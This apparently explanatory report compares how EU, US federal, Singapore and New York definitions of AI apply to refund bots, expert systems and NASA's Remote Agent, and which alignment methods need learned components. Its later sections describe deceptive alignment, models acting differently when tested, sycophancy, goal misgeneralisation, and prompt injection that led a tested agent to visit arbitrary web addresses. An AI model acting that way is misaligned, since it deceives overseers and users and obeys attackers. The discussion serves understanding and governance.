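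Suppose the goal is to photograph an asteroid at noon. The planner might schedule a turn at 11:30 and reserve power for the camera, and the executive would command the turn. If the spacecraft didn't move, the diagnosis part would search its model for a fault that would explain this, such as a stuck valve. It would then suggest a recovery, or the planner would search for a schedule that didn't need the valve.

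Nobody wrote those schedules in advance, so Remote Agent meets even Shavit and colleagues' definition. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a reasonable profile would be A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.4 and G.2, which is close to Waymo's and higher than bot D's on autonomy and goal complexity. None of the three parts needs training, although a strict component check would still have to establish whether anyone had fitted the numbers that guided the planner's search. Remote Agent also passes the causal test within limits. It can change its plan when a valve stops producing thrust if the model can represent that failure, but engineers on the ground would have to adapt the system to any other change.

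Smith, Clark and colleagues (1999) warned before the flight that such software poses testing difficulties that traditional flight software doesn't. Testers can rehearse a fixed command sequence, but a planner may produce a schedule they have never seen.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11 a.m. on 17 May 1999. The next day, Pecheur, who worked on verification at NASA Ames, recorded that the experiment was suspended after a deadlock in the executive. In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue. For example, one part checks for a message, finds none and goes to sleep until another part wakes it. If the message arrives between the check and the sleep, the wake-up signal comes too early and the sleeping part never wakes.

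McHale's trade-press report quotes NASA's Nicola Muscettola as saying the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. Ordinary runs can miss a rare fault, just as they could miss bot C's old classifier. Once engineers understood the error, they judged it safe to continue without repairing it immediately. They had Remote Agent generate a new plan, and it flew the spacecraft for another six hours on 21 May. NASA officials said the two sessions, 35 hours in total, met all the experiment's objectives.

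NASA researchers had already found the same kind of error by a different method. Early in the executive's development, they examined it with SPIN, a model checker, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A model checker explores every order in which parallel parts of a simplified program can take their steps. Two parts with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an ordinary test run tries only one of them. The researchers first simplified the executive's Lisp code and translated it by hand, which took about six weeks according to Pecheur, while the checking took less than a week. They found five concurrency errors, which the developers acknowledged testing would not have found.

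After the deadlock, NASA staff spent a weekend finding out whether verification could have caught it. One group picked out suspect sections of code, and another modelled and checked them. The bug was identical to one of the five that researchers had found two years earlier by modelling a different part of the system, but this one went undetected until the flight.

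## What official definitions include and exclude

Software like Remote Agent, which needed no training, would probably count as AI under EU law, but probably not under the rules for US federal agencies. Bot B, whose £63 limit came from past claims, may well count as AI under the US rules but not under EU law.

### The EU's definition

Most of the EU AI Act's rules apply to "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines. In its guidelines of 29 July 2025, the European Commission divides that definition into seven elements:

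1. The system is machine-based.
2. Its designers meant it to operate with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence physical or virtual environments.

Bot A meets nearly all of these elements. It runs on a computer, has an objective that staff gave it, decides claims without anyone controlling each output, and moves money. The word "may" makes the third element optional, so a system with frozen weights can still be an AI system. Inference is therefore the element that excludes most ordinary software.

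In EU law, *inference* is the capacity to derive from inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes it as both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. The Commission says this capability refers mainly to the building phase, before deployment, and cites the OECD's 2024 memorandum on the OECD definition of AI for an overview of the phases. On this reading, bot C's classifier infers because training produced its model, even though the model never changes in use.

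The guidelines also quote a wider definition from the technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, which describes inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. In AI, a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. Bot A would meet this definition because it applies a rule (pay recent claims under £50) to facts (this claim is recent and for £40) and concludes that it should pay. The Commission considers its own reading compatible with the standard, but the ISO wording lacks the limit in recital 12, under which the Act's definition should not cover systems that work by "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

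### Written rules that count as AI

That limit does not seem to exclude every system without a learned component. Recital 12 names two families of techniques that enable inference. One is machine learning, and the other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from knowledge that people have encoded. In paragraph 39 of the guidelines, the Commission's examples of these approaches include expert systems, inference engines, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission mentions early medical diagnosis programs, whose developers encoded what a range of doctors knew so that the program could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

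So a program can be an AI system even if people wrote all its rules. Whether it counts seems to depend on what it does with them. Bot A checks a claim against each rule in an order set by staff. The expert system for lost parcels chains its rules together, so that one rule's conclusion triggers the next. The Commission lists chaining among the operations that let such systems "reason". In paragraph 46, it excludes "basic data processing", but only where a program uses neither machine learning nor logic-based inference.

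In a small program, this difference is slight. An engineer could replace the three parcel rules with one long condition: if the courier's record shows a delivery, the customer says nothing came and there is no signature, refund the customer and bill the courier. The new program would treat every such claim as the old one did, but it would no longer chain rules together. It would be odd if this change took it outside the Act, but the guidelines leave that possible. Paragraph 55 adds to the doubt by mentioning "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from expert systems that count as AI.

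Chess programs are another awkward case. A classic program uses *minimax* search, which assumes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply. Looking one move and one reply ahead, it chooses

m* = argmax_m min_r E(m, r)

where m is the program's move, r is the opponent's reply and E is a score for the resulting position. People can write E by hand, for example by counting 1 for each pawn and 5 for each rook. Suppose one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. The program compares the worst outcomes, −5 and 0, and plays the second move.

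In paragraph 48, the Commission calls a minimax chess program a "classical heuristic" and excludes it from the definition because it can assess positions without prior learning from data. But the same is true of the medical expert systems that the definition includes, and minimax is a search method, which paragraph 39 also includes. The Commission says more generally that the excluded systems have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. This doesn't separate the two cases either, since a chess program may examine thousands of positions before a move, while an expert system may reach a diagnosis after applying ten rules.

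A lawyer could cite paragraph 39 to argue that the definition covers the van planner, or paragraph 48 to argue that it doesn't. Remote Agent is easier to classify because it also diagnosed faults from a symbolic model of the spacecraft, which closely fits recital 12's description of knowledge-based approaches.

### Learned systems that the guidelines leave out

The Commission also excludes some systems that use machine learning. Paragraphs 42 to 45 cover models that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. In one example, a weather forecaster uses a trained model to approximate cloud processes so that a physics-based simulation runs faster. In another, a satellite operator uses a trained model to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission considers that such models improve computational performance without intelligently adjusting how the system makes decisions.

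This distinction is hard to apply, as the neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system, show. They approximate a calculated table in far less memory, so they resemble the "learned approximations" in paragraph 42. But in some situations they give different advice from the table, so they change decisions as well as the computing resources needed. The same question would arise if an insurer trained a network to imitate a slow pricing calculation.

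Paragraph 49 also excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission's examples include predicting that a share price will equal its historical average, using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's, and estimating how long a support request will take from the average time past requests took. A script that contains last year's average delivery time therefore has a learned component but isn't an AI system.

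Bot B is harder to classify. Its limit came from a simple calculation, which sounds like a basic statistical learning rule. But the Commission's examples are mostly averages used for rough forecasts or as baselines for better models, while bot B's limit determines whether a customer gets paid without a person reviewing the claim. The guidelines don't settle whether the calculation's simplicity or its use matters more.

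Paragraph 49's test is based on performance, not method. Taken literally, it means a vendor whose large neural network forecasts demand no better than an average could argue that the network isn't an AI system. The Commission presumably meant this exclusion only for simple methods that work.

### The dispute over the guidelines

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to these exclusions when the Commission first published them. The July version still contains the sentences that ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticised.

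One objection is about logistic regression, a decades-old method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A shop might estimate the probability p that a claim is fraudulent like this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −2 + 1.5 × (no photograph) + 1 × (first order) + 0.5 × (late claim)

Each bracket is 1 if its description fits the claim and 0 otherwise. For a first order with no photograph, z is 0.5 and p is about 62%. The four numbers come from a calculation over past claims, so they are learned.

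Paragraph 42 mentions linear and logistic regression, but ICCL argues that systems using them are outside the Act only in the context of improving optimisation. If an authority uses logistic regression to evaluate who is eligible for public assistance, the fitting adjusts a decision-making model, and paragraph 45 doesn't exclude that. This reading seems better than a blanket exclusion, which would let a welfare office avoid the Act's strictest requirements by choosing an older technique, even though applicants would face the same decisions.

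ICCL also finds a contradiction with recital 12, which says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL reads this as meaning that any one of the three is enough. The Commission accepts that the optimisation models in paragraph 42 can infer, but still classes them as basic data processing. ICCL also calls it strange that the Commission's reasons include a method's many years of use and its basic performance. ICCL is right about the years of use, because a method's age is a poor guide to how it affects an applicant.

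The best argument for the Commission's guidelines is that a lot of software contains a fitted number. If every average or trend line made a program an AI system, companies would have to assess a huge number of spreadsheets. The law firm Linklaters thinks the guidelines should at least give some assurance that many traditional computing systems aren't meant to be covered. Including expert systems makes sense too, because a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient whether the system's rules came from doctors or from data. The Commission also had to work with a recital that includes knowledge-based approaches and excludes simple human-written rules. The Commission warns readers not to apply the definition mechanically and states that no exhaustive list is possible.

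This defence works better for the expert systems than for the exclusions. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so counting a harmless average as AI would usually place little burden on its owner. The exclusions matter most for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, where ICCL's objection is strongest. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

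Companies now have more time to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU amended the Act this year, and it will take full effect in 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its summary of the high-risk areas doesn't mention ordinary shop refunds, so bot D may be an AI system but not a high-risk one.

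### The US federal definition

M-25-21, the OMB memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence act and adds technical context in section 5. OMB excludes robotic process automation and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn solely by repeating an observed practice exactly, which fits a tool that records a clerk's clicks and replays them. But agencies cannot treat a system as too simple to count as AI because its model has few parameters, is a basic type or was trained on little data.

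These instructions are compatible because the exclusion depends on who defined the behaviour, while the warning is about complexity. Bot A is excluded because people defined all of its rules, regardless of its size. OMB doesn't let an agency exclude bot B just because it has only one fitted number. An agency that ran bot B should probably count it as AI, though the bot would still have to meet the 2019 definition. The Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to basic statistical learning.

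The word "other" in OMB's sentence implies that robotic process automation is excluded because people defined its rules. That reason no longer applies if a recorder uses a trained image model to find buttons, so such a product shouldn't be excluded just because its vendor calls it robotic process automation.

The federal definition excludes an expert system if people wrote all of its rules, though the Commission might include it. The federal definition probably also excludes a minimax program with a hand-written scoring function, because people wrote the search procedure too, even though no rule states which move to play.

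The federal wording doesn't perfectly separate systems with a learned component from those without one either. OMB separately defines an "AI system", using another statute, as one that operates in whole or in part with "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms" or other forms of AI. The word "static" brings in models with frozen weights. But the definition excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation systems. A navigation system can contain travel times learned from millions of journeys, so this exclusion depends on how people buy the product rather than how it works.

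M-25-21 binds federal agencies, so the shop doesn't have to follow it. The shop could still use the memo's definition in an internal policy, since that definition is easier to apply than the EU's once the team knows where each part came from.

### Definitions of AI agents

Official texts on agents are narrower because they are mostly written with language models in mind. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework states that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. It instead describes common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. IMDA accepts that some agents are rule-based but focuses on those built on generative models. It lists a language model as the first core component of these agents and calls it the agent's "brain".

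An earlier section described a bot whose code a language model wrote once. Although a generative model wrote the bot, the bot isn't "built on" one in the sense used here, because no model runs when a claim arrives. IMDA describes the model as processing instructions, interpreting users' inputs and calling tools, so the finished bot is outside its focus. The EU and US definitions are harder to apply. If the model chose the £50 limit and nobody reviewed it, the rules weren't defined solely by humans, but it's also doubtful that the finished code infers anything in the EU's sense.

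The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, uses a stricter definition than IMDA's list of common features. According to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), AI agent systems "consist of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software". The scaffolding gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Bot D meets this definition, but Bots A, B and C and Remote Agent do not.

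NIST wrote this definition for a request for comments on security, which imposes no duties on anyone who runs an agent. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and concentrates on risks from the machine-learning models inside them, such as hidden instructions in a document that hijack the agent. It sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. Bot A can have a faulty login check, so it may be insecure even though it falls outside NIST's definition.

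Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel security threats and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. NIST is less precise in the introduction to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which refers to "agents capable of autonomous actions" without mentioning a generative model. That phrase could describe the van planner, so a team that cites "NIST's definition" should name the document.

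### Six systems compared

The table applies the EU, US federal and Singapore texts to the four refund bots and two hand-written systems. The US column assumes that a federal agency runs the system. "Outside the focus" means that IMDA's guidance doesn't concentrate on that kind of system. This is weaker than an exclusion, because IMDA doesn't deny that the system could be an agent.

| System | Learned component? | EU AI Act and guidelines | US federal (M-25-21) | Singapore (IMDA) |
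|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A: typed rules | No | Probably not AI: it executes rules that people defined | Not AI: only human-defined rules | Outside the focus |
| Bot B: one fitted limit | Yes | Unclear: the limit may come from a "basic statistical learning rule" | Probably AI: simplicity is no excuse | Outside the focus |
| Bot C: photograph classifier | Yes | AI: it uses a trained image classifier | AI, for the functions that rely on the classifier | Outside the focus: the classifier isn't generative |
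| Bot D: language model chooses the steps | Yes | AI | AI | Covered |
| Expert system with hand-written rules | No | Can be AI, as in medical diagnosis; unclear for the three parcel rules | Not AI: only human-defined rules | Outside the focus |
| Minimax chess program with a hand-written score | No | Not AI, under paragraph 48 | Probably not AI | Outside the focus |

All three texts cover bot D, and none clearly covers bot A. They differ mostly on the systems in between. Coverage in the federal column most closely matches whether a system has a learned component. In the Singapore column, two of the three systems with learned components are outside the text's focus.

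Whether a rule applies also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. OMB's requirements apply to the parts of bot C that rely on the classifier. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems are broader for linked systems. According to Mondaq, if several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would treat the combination as a single AI system. This is meant to stop companies from splitting a system to avoid the rules, and it also covers agents that coordinate linked actions. For example, a hiring agent divided into a reader, a scorer and a ranker would still count as one system.

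A "no" in any of these columns refers to only one text. Laws on automated decisions, for example, can still apply to bot A regardless of the technique it uses.

### When deployers judge themselves

The organisation that uses or sells the software usually makes the first decision about whether a rule applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, provides the best evidence of what can result. If a tool meets the law's definition, the employer must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

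As *Null Compliance* (2024) explains, the definition covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The definition therefore depends on both the technology and how the employer uses it.

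Suppose two companies buy the same trained model for scoring CVs. One weights the score at 40%, and a written test and references at 30% each. The other weights the score at 33%, the test at 34% and the references at 33%. Only the first company has to publish an audit, although the learned component is identical and the scores may have nearly as much influence on who gets hired at the second.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not have used a covered tool. Others may not have heard of the law, may have decided that their tool was out of scope, or may have been waiting for an auditor. Some may have finished an audit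 and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't find it.

The study's title names this problem. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't tell how many of the others were required to. If 300 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 reports would mean 6% compliance. If only 20 did, they would mean 90%. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, which makes the second figure hard to believe, but researchers can't rule it out from the students' data. They also can't tell from the data whether employers who claimed to be out of scope did so because their tools contained no machine learning or because they gave the scores too little weight.

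The employers had reasons to stay outside the law's scope. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* converts to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. The city acted only on complaints, and job seekers could rarely tell whether an employer had used a covered tool to assess them.

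The published results are also suspiciously good. An audit reports an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Anything lower is a warning sign in US employment practice. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

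Two more years don't seem to have solved the problem. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and DLA Piper describes the audit as critical. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still attributes the law's limited effect to employers' discretion over scope, but it relies on earlier research and adds no new count.

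The most-cited EU figures come from appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study of 106 AI systems for business functions such as marketing and accounting. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI use in industry, classified the systems itself against drafts of the Act. It rated 19 (18%) as likely high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, and could not clearly classify the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

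This study can't show how deployers judge themselves, because no deployer took part in the classification. It also shows very little about the definition of AI. appliedAI asked whether each system was AI, but it had taken all 106 from a library of AI uses, so the answer was hardly in doubt. "Unclear" means that appliedAI couldn't tell whether a system was high-risk. For example, the drafts treated allocating tasks to workers as high-risk, and appliedAI wasn't sure whether suggesting a route to a lorry driver counts as allocating a task.

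Some of the uncertainty came from the short public descriptions appliedAI worked from, and it acknowledged that more detail might have reduced the number of unclear cases. The final Act also differs from the drafts. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis didn't consider Article 6(3), which exempts some systems from the high-risk class. Still, the study is decent evidence that people who know the subject can struggle to classify a system from a short description, which is often all a buyer has.

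Later work has only partly filled the gap. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classifies the riskiest use of AI at 628 German start-ups, but again the researchers did the classifying themselves, with help from a language model. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) examines how practitioners apply the Act's risk classes, which little earlier research had done, according to the paper. That is closer to self-classification, but it still concerns the level of risk. None of these studies measures how often deployers wrongly decide that their software isn't AI at all. To measure that, researchers would need to inspect the code and training records of a random sample of deployers and compare the results with what the deployers had concluded.

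The direction of the mistakes probably depends on incentives, and a company that expects an inspection has more reason to be cautious. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe, and it had heard from vendors that customers avoided AI that might fall into that class. In New York, an employer that decided it was out of scope saved the cost of an audit, and the city was unlikely to contact it.

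Regulators can make wrong exclusions easier to find by asking organizations to state them in writing. OMB requires each federal agency either to publish a plan for complying with M-25-21 or to state in writing that it doesn't use covered AI and doesn't expect to. Similarly, EU registration duties still apply to systems that leave the high-risk class through the AI Act's filter, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines*. But a company that first decides its software isn't an AI system has no reason to register it, so a mistake in that decision may leave no public trace.

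The shop can add a line to the decision record for each text it consulted, giving the fact it relied on and the passage it applied. For bot B, the line might read: "EU AI Act: unclear. A calculation over two years of claims set the £63 limit. Article 3(1), recital 12 and paragraph 49 of the guidelines of 29 July 2025; read on 10 November 2026." If the Commission revises paragraph 49, the owner of the record will know which decision to reopen.

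## Which alignment methods need something learned

Knowing which texts cover a bot doesn't settle which methods would affect it, partly because people use "alignment" in two senses. In the wide sense, it means making any system do what people intend, so even a plain script can be misaligned, as bot A was with the £120 coat. In the narrow sense, it covers the problems that come from training a system and the techniques for changing or examining what training produced. Almost nothing in the narrow sense applies to bot A. The failures show why, since each requires something different in the system.

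### Failures that need a trained model

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the intended one, and then pursues that goal competently in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even if the designers specified the goal correctly.

One of their examples is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved it to the middle, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. The agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests it had never been aiming for the coin. Training with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of the level was enough to fix this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also uses a coin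 example to distinguish this failure from *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective itself is wrong.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant with only three fitted numbers. It gives each flight a score,

score = θ₁ × cost + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. To find the weights, it searches for values that reproduce the past choices of its user, Alice. She strongly prefers non-stop flights, and also likes cheap flights and dislikes night ones. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2. The table shows one of her past choices and an invented new one.

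| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: non-stop, night, cost 7 (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight Alice chose, and they also agree on the other past choice in the example. She took the only non-stop flight each time, so her choices revealed little about how she feels about price or night flights. On the new list, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

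Bot B's £63 limit is also fitted, but the bot is too simple to fail in quite this way. Shah and colleagues count a failure as this type only if the system could do the intended task after a quick adjustment. If fraudsters switch to £45 claims, no limit can separate them from honest customers who claim £45, so bot B lacks the ability to do what the shop wants. Bot A was never trained, so it can't misgeneralise from training.

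Bot D could misgeneralise from its prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten sample dialogues about sums, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask the user for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Similarly, if every sample conversation in bot D's prompt includes a request for a photograph, the bot might ask a customer to photograph a parcel that never arrived. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how often it happens in practice.

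A related worry is that training might produce a system with an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for good weights. The network it finds might also be an optimiser, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors are red. The agent's own objective might become "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate skilfully to any red object.

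Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate outer alignment from inner alignment. *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between what people want and the objective they wrote down, while *inner alignment* concerns the gap between that objective and the one a mesa-optimiser ends up with. A hand-written planner is also an optimiser by their definition, but it searches with the objective a person wrote, so only the outer problem can arise. Bot C's classifier has learned weights but probably isn't an optimiser, since they say image classifiers generally aren't. Bot D's language model is harder to judge. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions that produce learned optimisers were very poorly understood.

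*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training on human ratings can cause it if the raters prefer answers that agree with them. Nobody writes it into the model. If Bot A had a rule that pays anyone who complains twice, this might look like the same failure from outside, but a person would have written that rule and could delete it.

Some trained models can also pick up cues that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues the training objective only as a means to its own objective. Bot A might have a test mode too, such as a line that skips the payment when an order number starts with "TEST". An engineer can find that line by searching the code, but with a trained model she has to look for the difference in its behaviour or its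 internal calculations.

### Injected instructions and wrong rules

*Prompt injection* means placing text where a system will read it and treat it as an instruction. The attack requires a component that interprets open-ended text, which in practice is almost always a language model. IMDA lists prompt injection among the risks specific to language models, and SQL injection, an attack on databases, among the vulnerabilities of traditional software.

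Bot A is open to SQL injection if its code pastes whatever a customer types in the "order number" box into a database command, because the customer can then type a command of her own. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the order number separately, so that the database never interprets it as a command. Bot D's developers have no equally reliable fix, because a language model processes its instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens.

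IMDA describes a test of this by Google and Singapore government agencies. The agent they tested operates a computer, and one of its jobs was to check the safety of other organisations' chatbots. When the testers tried a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies, the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses.

A "reason for return" box in bot A is harmless in this respect as long as the bot only stores the text. It may stop being harmless if the help-desk program later uses a language model to summarise the claim, so the team should track where free text goes after the bot collects it.

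A specification error can occur in any system that has a rule or an objective, so all four refund bots can have one. In a trained system, the error may be in the training objective, and correcting it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation.

### What an assessor would find in bot A

Suppose that the shop's head office has a checklist of alignment methods and sends an assessor to apply it to bot A.

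| Method | What it acts on | What the assessor finds in bot A |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | The model's weights | No weights; a bad rating is a bug report |
| Written constitution | The training process | No training; a programmer would have to turn each principle into a rule |
| Interpretability | Weights, and the values a network computes between input and output | Source code that an engineer can read |
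| Monitoring of stated reasoning | The text a model writes before it acts | No reasoning text, only a log of checks |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Results of tests of what a model can do | One fixed task |

A *constitution* is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Fortune (2026) adds that the model uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training.

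Bot A has no stage at which any of this could happen. A spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic wants models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules", but bot A can only follow specific rules. If the shop adopted a principle such as "be generous to regular customers", somebody would still have to decide how many orders make a customer regular and how much extra the bot should pay.

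Azar also mentions "hard constraints" in the constitution, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. How reliably Claude follows them depends on how well training worked, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals. A £50 cap in a payment tool's code, by contrast, blocks every larger payment. If bot D runs on Claude, the shop may benefit from the constitution, but it still needs the cap.

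*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal values. For bot A, an engineer can read the rules instead. This requires readable code as well as the absence of weights. The ACAS Xu decision diagrams, for example, take up 1.5 million lines of C, too many to read quickly.

The Singapore tests also show how monitoring stated reasoning can be useful. In another trial, a computer-use agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application didn't need. The testers reviewed its reasoning and found that it sometimes treated those details as relevant, or assumed it had to include everything it had received. According to IMDA, these findings could help the testers write more specific instructions.

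Bot A's log might contain the entry "amount 40, limit 50, pay". This entry is less informative than a paragraph of a model's reasoning, but more reliable if the code writes it when it makes the comparison. A model's stated reasoning is another output and can leave out something that influenced the decision.

Dangerous-capability thresholds come from AI developers' safety policies. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI systems. The first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has main sections on a safety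 roadmap, risk reports and governance, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix.

An assessor testing bot A for dangerous capabilities could only give it claim forms. She could truthfully write "no dangerous capabilities found", but the finding would be useless because the shop still wouldn't know whether a fraudster could empty the refund account. It might even do harm if a manager took it as proof that the bot was safe.

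### Controls that work on any software

Access limits, logging, human approval and shutdown act on what a program can reach and do, so they work whether a person wrote the program's behaviour or training produced it. The shop can limit bot A to an account that holds only a week's refunds, record each payment, send large claims to a person for approval and install a switch that stops all payments.

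Human approval can also come before a program runs. IMDA describes how the blockchain company Stability Solutions has employees vet outside messages before its public-facing agent receives them. The company does this partly to catch prompt attacks, but a clerk could check claim forms for bot A in the same way. The shop has 10,000 claims a month, so it would probably check only a sample.

Some general-purpose safeguards add a learned component. IMDA prefers fixed, system-level controls for higher-risk actions, but says model-based ones can be most effective where fixed rules can't easily define the risk, as with harmful content. If the shop adds a trained model that blocks suspicious claims before bot A pays them, the deployment becomes mixed. Interpretability methods, for example, would then apply, but only to the new filter.

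An off switch helps only if somebody uses it in time. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people may not know when to turn off a machine that works faster than they can follow. For bot A, the shop can partly solve this with a written rule that stops payments automatically once the day's total passes a set amount.

### A planner that closes every ticket

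A planner is a harder case than bot A because it finds actions that nobody listed. Suppose a company has 100 open support tickets and a budget of 200 units of staff time. Resolving a ticket takes 10 units, and closing it unresolved takes 1. A manager tells the planner to minimise the number of open tickets. If r is the number of tickets resolved and c the number closed unresolved, the planner has to

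minimise 100 − r − c, subject to 10r + c ≤ 200 and r + c ≤ 100

The planner can reach zero by closing all 100 tickets, which uses 100 units. It could also resolve up to 11 tickets and close the rest, but this would not score any higher. A planner that breaks ties by choosing the plan that uses the fewest units will close all 100 without resolving any.

The manager might try a penalty, so that each unresolved closure counts as half an open ticket. This changes surprisingly little: the planner now resolves 11 tickets and closes 89. The reason is that 10 units of time can either resolve one ticket or close ten. If the penalty is w, each closure improves the score by 1 − w, so ten closures are worth less than one resolution only if

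10(1 − w) < 1, which means w > 0.9

Stating the company's goal is simpler. The company wants to maximise r within the budget, without closing unresolved cases unless the customer agrees.

| Objective | Resolved | Closed unresolved | Still open | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest open tickets | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fewest open tickets, with a penalty of 0.5 per unresolved closure | 11 | 89 | 0 | 199 |
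| Most tickets resolved, no unresolved closures | 20 | 0 | 80 | 200 |

The corrected plan looks very bad on a dashboard that shows only open tickets, so the manager should change the dashboard too. Otherwise, she may be tempted to change the objective back.

The corrected objective also has a weakness. If some tickets take longer than others, the planner will keep choosing the quick ones, and a difficult ticket may wait forever. The manager could limit waiting time by using a planning language that lets her require a condition to hold throughout a plan, such as the one described in *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024). If the budget is too small to meet the limit, the planner will find no valid plan, and the manager will at least learn that she needs more staff.

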